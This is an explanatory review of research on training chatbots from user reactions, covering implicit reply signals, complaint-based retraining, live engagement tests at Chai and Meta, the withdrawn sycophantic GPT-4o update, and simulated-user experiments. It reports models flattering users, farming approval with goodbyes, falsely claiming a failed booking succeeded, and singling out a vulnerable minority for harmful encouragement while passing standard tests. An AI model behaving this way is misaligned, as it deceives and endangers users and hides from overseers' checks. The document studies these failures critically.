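Crowdworkers and users disagreed about nonsense and repetition. Crowdworkers found less of both in BlenderBot 3x, while users marked both slightly more often. The estimated counts are small, at roughly 30 complaints of nonsense against 22 and 15 of repetition against 9, so the differences may be due to chance. If the increases are real, one would expect the crowdworkers' test to miss them, since users see the whole conversation unfold and notice when the bot repeats itself. Some of the complaints about nonsense may also concern false claims that crowdworkers, and a reward model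 trained on their judgments, would miss.

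## Learning from users' replies without ratings

BlenderBot 3x learned from ratings, and the most useful ones came from paid crowdworkers. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to learn without ratings. They judged 3.1 million bot messages from the conversations Meta had released only by what the user did after each one. Crowdworkers preferred the new system's replies when it chose messages likely to get a long or joyful answer, but not when it chose messages likely to get any answer. Later studies retrained stronger models on users' follow-up messages. Most reported gains, but these often came more from filtering and better base models than from what users wrote.

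### From the user's next message to a label

Pang and colleagues tested six signals. Each one turns the user's next message into a yes-or-no label for the bot's message before it.

| Signal | The bot's message counts as good if the user | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply | replies | 67.8% |
| 5 words | writes at least 5 words | 62.4% |
| 20 words | writes at least 20 words | 76.1% |
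| Not negative | writes at least 5 words, positive or neutral in tone | 60.3% |
| Positive | writes at least 5 words, positive in tone | 67.0% |
| Joy | writes at least 5 words that express joy | 67.5% |

Existing models judged the tone and emotion. They struggled with very short messages, which is one reason for the five-word minimum.

If a bot asks a user where she last went hiking, she might reply, "We went to Snowdonia in May and it rained the whole time, but the kids loved it." Her reply has 17 words, so the bot's question counts as good under the 5-word rule, and probably under the joy rule, but bad under the 20-word rule. A 30-word reply about how stupid the question was would count as good under the 20-word rule. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat all six signals as rough stand-ins for quality.

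For each signal, the team trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the bot's message. The classifier can't use the user's answer because the user hasn't answered yet when the bot is choosing what to send. A released BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters then generated 20 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This trained only the classifier on user data and left the chatbot itself unchanged. See and Manning had reranked replies in a similar way to avoid dissatisfaction in the Alexa Prize.

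The accuracies come from tests with equal numbers of good and bad messages, so guessing would score 50%. They are low because a person's next message depends on much more than what the bot just said. The team dropped three other signals that were even harder to predict, including how many more messages the user would send.

Another weakness of "any reply" is that it counts almost every bot message as good, since at most one message in each conversation goes unanswered. Even then, the user often probably just had to leave. On this classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the bot's ordinary replies averaged 0.957, which left little room to select replies with higher scores.

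### What improved and what got worse

Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, one from the bot with reranking and one from the bot without it, and the majority decided. They had been told that a good response is sensible, engaging and friendly. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the reranked reply won minus the percentage it lost. With the 20-word signal, for example, it won 43% and lost 31%, so the win rate was +12.

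The other columns come from a language model, GPT-3.5, which checked 200 replies from each version for particular kinds of behaviour.

| Replies chosen by | Win rate | Asks for information | Off topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The chatbot's own probabilities | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
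| 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for the 20-word and joy signals were significant at the 5% level. Even these are probably a little too high, because the team ran 100 comparisons for every version, then another 100 only for the versions that were doing well, and counted both batches. Some of the benefit also comes from having 20 candidates to choose from. When crowdworkers compared the two best versions with one that sent the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability, the leads shrank to 7.5 points for the 20-word signal and 4 for joy.

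Choosing messages that would get any reply raised the share of controversial ones from 17.0% to 24.5%, possibly because people find it hard to ignore a provocation. Choosing messages that would get a joyful reply halved the share to 8.5%. With 200 replies per version, I estimate margins of error of about 8 points for the rise and 6.5 for the fall, so the evidence for the fall is stronger. Pang and colleagues link controversy to signals based on conversation length in general, but the 20-word version produced the same share of controversial messages as the original bot.

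A less controversial bot is not always better. Pang and colleagues point out that it may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or something bad that has happened to the user.

Every version asked for information more often, and the "not negative" version did so in 60% of its messages. Asking a question is an easy way to get a five-word reply. Reranking itself caused some of the increase, since choosing by probability also raised the figure to 43%. A question can make a single reply more engaging, but asking too many is probably why Hugging Face's bot lost the human evaluation in ConvAI2. Crowdworkers saw only one new message at a time, so they could not have noticed if a bot asked too many questions.

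GPT-3.5's judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time on simple questions, such as whether a message asked for information. Its judgments of which of two replies was better matched theirs only 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers, so the win rates in the table come from people.

The new versions of the bot chose messages that a classifier predicted would please users, but Pang and colleagues did not deploy any of these versions, so no users responded to the messages. The researchers suggest that another round of deployment could show when a bot asks too many questions and help correct it.

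### Turning a complaint into a better answer

The length of a user's reply is a poor measure of satisfaction when people use a chatbot for practical tasks. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a sample checked by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were new and unrelated requests. For example, a 30-word request for a cover letter doesn't show that the user liked the recipe they got before it.

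*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study by Jin and colleagues, used what people wrote to the chatbot as feedback. The researchers looked for messages in which a user tried a request again and added feedback, such as asking for more detail. The model then rewrote its earlier answer using that feedback. This produced a pair of answers to the same request, with the rewrite marked as better. The ratings used to train BlenderBot 3x did not provide such pairs.

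The team trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y^-$ the original answer and $y^+$ the rewrite. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. Training raises the likelihood of the rewrite relative to the original. $p$ is a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model wrote from their past conversations. Including it lets the model learn, for example, to use statistics with a person who likes them rather than with everyone.

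To find out how much the feedback mattered, the team also trained a model on rewrites produced without it. Language models acted as judges for all the scores below. For the first column, the judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in conversations held out from training.

| Llama 3.1 8B trained on | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
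| Nothing further | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

On the held-out conversations, 13.8 of the 19.5 points of improvement did not depend on what users had said. On the two standard benchmarks, which test general requests, the feedback added at most about one point. It seems to have helped mainly with requests like those in the training data, from people whose tastes the model could learn.

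Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the retrained model to the original 72.6% of the time. This confirms that the model improved, but the judges didn't compare it with the model trained without feedback.

The team discarded low-quality examples, including rewrites that an existing reward model scored below the original answer. This filtering was essential, since without it the gain on the held-out conversations was only 2.5 points. Like BlenderBot 3x, the method used conversations supplied by users but still relied on a separate judge of quality.

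To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the team replaced them with answers from Llama but kept the users' messages. Some of the users' complaints must therefore have been about faults that the new answers didn't have.

A model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 people. Peng and colleagues also got better reward models when the same amount of feedback came from ten times as many users. This is a good reason to collect data from the public instead of a small panel, even if the panel is more careful.

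### When complaints make a model worse

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports less encouraging results. Its team had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. In one version, the model was given the complaint along with the request, and in the other, only the request. The team then fine-tuned two older chatbots on the answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. GPT-4 scored the results.

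| Chatbot and source of requests | MT-Bench: request only | With complaint | WildBench: request only | With complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna even ended up below its original score of 26.0. A simpler method, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, also had mixed results and lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both sets of conversations.

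One likely reason is that many complaints add a new wish instead of pointing out a mistake. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A chatbot trained to give the vegan recipe in reply to the first message learns to guess at things nobody has asked for. This is a particular handicap on WildBench, whose requests already spell out what people want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model check which complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% did. Jin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving the model a description of each user.

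Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless think that earlier tests underrated feedback because language models are poor at judging it. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors on its own and 77.9% when told how to fix them. A larger model fixed 86.3% and 95.6%. When the larger model had fixed an error only with feedback, they showed both revisions, but not the feedback, to a separate judge. It preferred the corrected revision just 54.6% of the time.

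With complaints from real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected revision only 34% of the time. This figure is less reliable, because another language model decided whether a complaint had been resolved, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experiment also involved no retraining. Its result may explain why a reward model in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* often preferred answers written without the complaint. It doesn't easily explain the fall on WildBench, where the chatbots were answering new requests with no complaint to resolve.

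### Finding the words that caused the complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use complaints without rewriting the answer. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it had before:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

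Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, $x$ the conversation and $o$ the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the complaint changes the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and that of "water" from 0.30 to 0.03. Then $A_i$ is +0.10 for "YES" and −2.30 for "water", so training keeps the answer and removes the extra words. The Cringe loss used for BlenderBot 3x would have penalised every word. If the user's next message is unrelated, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

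The team trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead gave scores of 50.7% and 84.5%, and performance on difficult maths and coding requests fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The gains are small, but the method needs no ratings or reward model.

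Simply imitating the logged answers did far more harm, cutting a smaller Qwen3 model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because some of the answers came from older, weaker models. Reusing a deployed model's answers without judging them had barely helped BlenderBot 3x, and it makes less sense the more the model being trained surpasses the one that produced the answers.

### Complaints about answers that were right

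Some users complain because a model has correctly refused a harmful request. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell these complaints from justified ones. Peng and colleagues measured how much damage complaints about correct refusals can do.

Researchers used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat by how satisfied the user seemed, then trained reward models on 186,000 examples. Like Pang and colleagues, they counted some engaged follow-up questions as mild approval. A second check corrected about 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. With those corrections, the smaller reward model scored a proper refusal higher than a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them.

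Just 0.3% of the data made a surprisingly large difference. Refusals are rare in WildChat, at under 1% of the responses sampled in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, so much of what the reward model learned about them may have come from the 572 wrong labels. The correction also made the model worse on harmless requests that sounded sensitive, where its preference for a helpful answer over a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

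With the corrections, the larger reward model was better than several much bigger models at distinguishing correct answers from merely well-presented ones, but it did worse on a general benchmark. Peng and colleagues then used it to retrain a language model, which improved at maths, creative writing and following instructions.

### What happens after many rounds

All the training results above come from fixed sets of old conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also updated models during up to 1,500 new exchanges. The models picked up the users' tastes, but a language model played the users. Systems such as *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) now update a personal assistant while its owner uses it, so small errors in reading users' reactions could build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested whether such errors build up in small language models that worked by day and retrained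 every night on the attempts that had seemed to go well. The users were simulated and the models did tasks instead of chatting, but few other experiments follow the same model through so many rounds.

In the main test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters bought products in an online shop. When it learned only from purchases that really matched the request, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own work, it reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two.

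Kongsilp then used a separate model to classify attempts as successes or failures from the shoppers' reactions. An early version counted polite replies as approval. The assistant bought nothing for one shopper, who thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the attempt became a training example. Three of the five models trained this way collapsed after the first night. Pang and colleagues' joy signal has the same weakness, because a warm thank-you of five words or more would make the failed message before it count as good.

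A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of their training examples were wrong, but they had only about two new examples a day. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

A chatbot can read users' reactions correctly and still learn from its failures as if they were successes, if users can't tell whether the work was done. In a second test, simulated customers asked an airline's or shop's assistant to change bookings and orders, but could not see the database. They often sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it had got wrong, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Some of this drop had another cause, since the success rate also fell,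 to 13%, when models were trained only on real successes.

Developers can combine what users say with a result they can check, if there is one. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a shopping assistant on customers' purchases as well as their complaints. Small talk has no comparable result. Users can tell whether a chatbot's message was friendly or on topic, but a user who believes its false claim about an election may well send a long, happy reply.

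## Live tests in commercial chatbots: engagement and approval as training signals

A company with millions of users can test a retrained chatbot on them directly. Chai Research used its users' behaviour to make a chatbot more engaging, and 30% more new users were still active a month later than with the original version. Chai didn't report whether the chatbot had become more truthful or better for people. Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions and got 28% more of them, but by Meta's own scores the assistant became slightly less helpful and less safe. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in a live test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

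### What a live test shows and what it misses

In a randomised live test, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the old model and others to the new one over the same period. The users in the two groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in behaviour must come from the models. Users also respond to what the new model says. An offline test on old conversations, like the one in which crowdworkers judged BlenderBot 3x, can't show how people react to a new model over twenty messages.

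A live test detects only the effects the company measures. A user who believes a false answer may give it a thumbs up and come back the next day. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people, and a model that made all seven worse could still win the test.

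### Chai: rewarding replies that keep people talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe live tests on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They considered engagement the most important quality of a social chatbot. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter language model on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. At each turn, the model wrote four candidate replies, and a much smaller reward model picked one. Users' reactions trained only the model that chose among the candidates, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

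The team tried three signals that a reply was good: the user kept talking afterwards, didn't press the button for a different reply, or gave it enough stars out of four. The app asked for stars on 5% of replies. In the longest test, separate groups of new users talked to chatbots with different reward models for 30 days. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

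| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so the combined signal's lead over the second signal could be due to chance. Irvine and colleagues report only relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, the combined signal would have raised that to 13.

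Users can return more often without having much longer conversations. The model that predicted requests for a different reply barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as the model that predicted whether people would keep talking. The other model reduced these requests just as much, so removing bad replies doesn't seem to explain the difference in retention, and Irvine and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

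Star ratings helped less. Choosing replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while choosing replies likely to get all four lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Since 84% of ratings were four stars, the lower ratings probably provided most of the information.

Training on ten times as much user data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and using a reward model ten times as large added 5. The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 70%, though the largest in its tables is 51%, and a version that also switched to a different chatbot gained 54%. The paper also looks unfinished, with an "X" in several places where a number should be.

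When measuring average conversation length, the team ignored every conversation of more than 100 messages. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and a few very long ones could distort the average. The cutoff makes statistical sense, but it leaves out the heaviest users, for whom an engaging chatbot is most likely to be a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have led to the heavy use, but a company that trains its chatbot to increase use has a reason to find out whether they did.

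Chai also had a financial interest in long conversations, because it limited people who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. Irvine and colleagues report no test of accuracy, safety or wellbeing, and they don't describe how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. Those differences would have been worth checking, because Pang and colleagues later found that choosing messages likely to get any reply made a bot more controversial.

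### Meta AI: rewarding replies that get hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used approval as the training signal instead. Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to stay. Users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations may exist because people who already liked the assistant were more likely both to give approval and to keep using it.

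The reward model was trained on a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Hearts, like thumbs, rate a single reply without comparing it to another. In a side experiment on public data, Han and colleagues found that a reward model trained on individually rated replies was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs.

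The reward model also predicted live results well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give refusals a heart.

For this reason the team didn't train for hearts alone. Two more reward models, based on paid annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest combined score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and counted hearts on about a million messages from each. The helpfulness, safety and refusal figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

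| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Wrong refusals | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million messages, the middle version 1,100 and the last version 1,280. Han and colleagues' 95% interval for the middle version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. They treated every message as independent, but some users give many hearts, so the true interval is wider and this gain could be due to chance. The last version's gain is almost certainly too large to be chance.

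The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart to a friendly last message, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for example to a user typing gibberish.

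These goodbyes were easy to spot, but they explain little of the increase. Even if every extra "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, replacing 2% of messages with them would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. People may well have enjoyed the conversations more, but the heart count doesn't measure whether they got better answers.

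Both versions trained to get hearts asked about half as many closing questions as the baseline, whereas Pang and colleagues' bots, trained to get replies, had asked more questions than before. The two signals changed the chatbots' behavior in opposite ways because a question invites users to reply, while a goodbye invites them to leave a heart. Neither change was necessarily what users needed.

Helpfulness fell less than Han and colleagues' figures of 4% and 16% suggest. Percentages of this score mean little because it has no natural zero. Their helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies so that a difference $d$ between two scores corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring reply. By that formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the middle version's about 52% of the time, and to the last version's about 56% of the time.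 These figures are rough because they use average scores, and the same reward model also guided the training.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised everything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

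OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of shaping its models and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the second account, the update had added a further reward signal based on these ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI thought that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

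OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the extra signal. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The evidence therefore suggests that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were an important cause of the flattery, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

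Before the release, OpenAI had run offline tests of ability and safety, asked experts to try the model, and compared it with others in a live A/B test. The offline results looked good, but none of the offline tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return each day. OpenAI's live tests count users' thumbs ratings, so this one measured the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win. Meta's live test of BlenderBot 3x had a milder form of this weakness, since it counted likes and the reward model had learned partly from likes.

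Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. According to both accounts, the company released the model because its metrics were good.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good, to give more weight to experts' impressions, and to try some models with volunteers first. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. That change might not have prevented the mistake, because the flattering version also had a higher daily return rate.

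Restoring the old version didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too flattering, and these included the restored version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of them, and some of these people were probably already vulnerable. The cases show why a company can't rely on average approval to reveal harm.

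### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers can't ethically retrain a chatbot on the approval of vulnerable people to see what happens, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. Over several rounds, the team trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones. The chatbot was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which already had safety training.

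In one setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking system returned an error, and users who heard about the error gave bad ratings. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked, and these users, like the customers in Kongsilp's simulation, couldn't see what had happened.

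The team then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others sound advice. This model scored the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and it would have won an A/B test that measured average approval.

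These results depend on how the researchers told the simulated users to react. They show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit users who react this way, if they exist, but not how many real users would give a thumbs up to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. In that setting, users who follow harmful advice enjoy the result and then rate the chatbot more highly. The GPT-4o update is evidence that real users reward flattery, which is a much milder failing, but not that ChatGPT learned to pick out vulnerable people.

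### Can other objectives keep approval in check?

No company described here trained a general assistant on approval alone, and one could reasonably argue that the dangers come from giving approval too much weight. Han and colleagues' middle version offers the best live evidence for this argument. It showed no repeated goodbyes and lost little helpfulness. But its gain in hearts was small and uncertain, and it gave slightly more unsafe replies than the baseline (12.8% against 11.4%), even though safety was one of its objectives.

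Which reply wins also depends on how the developer combines the objectives. In a made-up example, a goodbye scores 0.9 for hearts and 0.5 for helpfulness, while a proper answer scores 0.2 and 0.7. With weights of 0.3 on hearts and 0.7 on helpfulness, the goodbye wins by 0.62 to 0.55 because its higher hearts score outweighs its lower helpfulness score. If the developer instead rejects any reply with a helpfulness score below 0.6 and then compares hearts, the answer wins. Han and colleagues suggest this kind of rule to address the goodbyes, but they didn't test it.

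Adding other training objectives helps only if they target the specific failing. OpenAI already trained GPT-4o for correctness, helpfulness and safety, but the model still flattered users. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to a passage of its model report quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI's early measurements in real use showed a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

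These improvements are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, and a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. Some outside evidence also suggests improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford University psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems.

Williams and colleagues' simulations are less encouraging. Mixing in safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the error and learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really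 wanted to go to New York in such weather. The second model often failed to flag this as harmful.

Paid annotators can't be relied on to guard against flattery either, because they also like agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written replies that confirmed a misconception over more accurate ones. A developer who wants to prevent flattery has to measure it directly, whether the approval comes from users or annotators.

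### How developers use feedback now

Some users complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer in response. The announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, says that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, a side effect that users' approval couldn't reveal. The commercial pressure remained, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

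OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company may use ChatGPT conversations for training unless the user opts out, and that it doesn't use business customers' data by default. Users who have opted out can still rate a reply, but OpenAI's help page warns that the feedback will include the entire conversation. The policy doesn't explain how much weight ratings have in training. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, including prompts with sensitive personal information.

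To find out where its models flatter people, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude models from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and looked for those in which people asked for personal guidance. It also trained Claude Opus 4.7 on examples of guidance and found half as much sycophancy in the model's relationship advice as in the previous version's, though other differences between the two versions may have contributed.

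A system can also learn from what users do with its answers. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion tool on the code that programmers eventually left in place, whether or not they had accepted its suggestion. Programmers then accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%. Acceptance is also a form of approval, but the tool was trained on code that someone had taken responsibility for. The method imitates users, as LIGHT did, and imitation suits both systems because the user and the model have the same task, which here is writing the next line of code.
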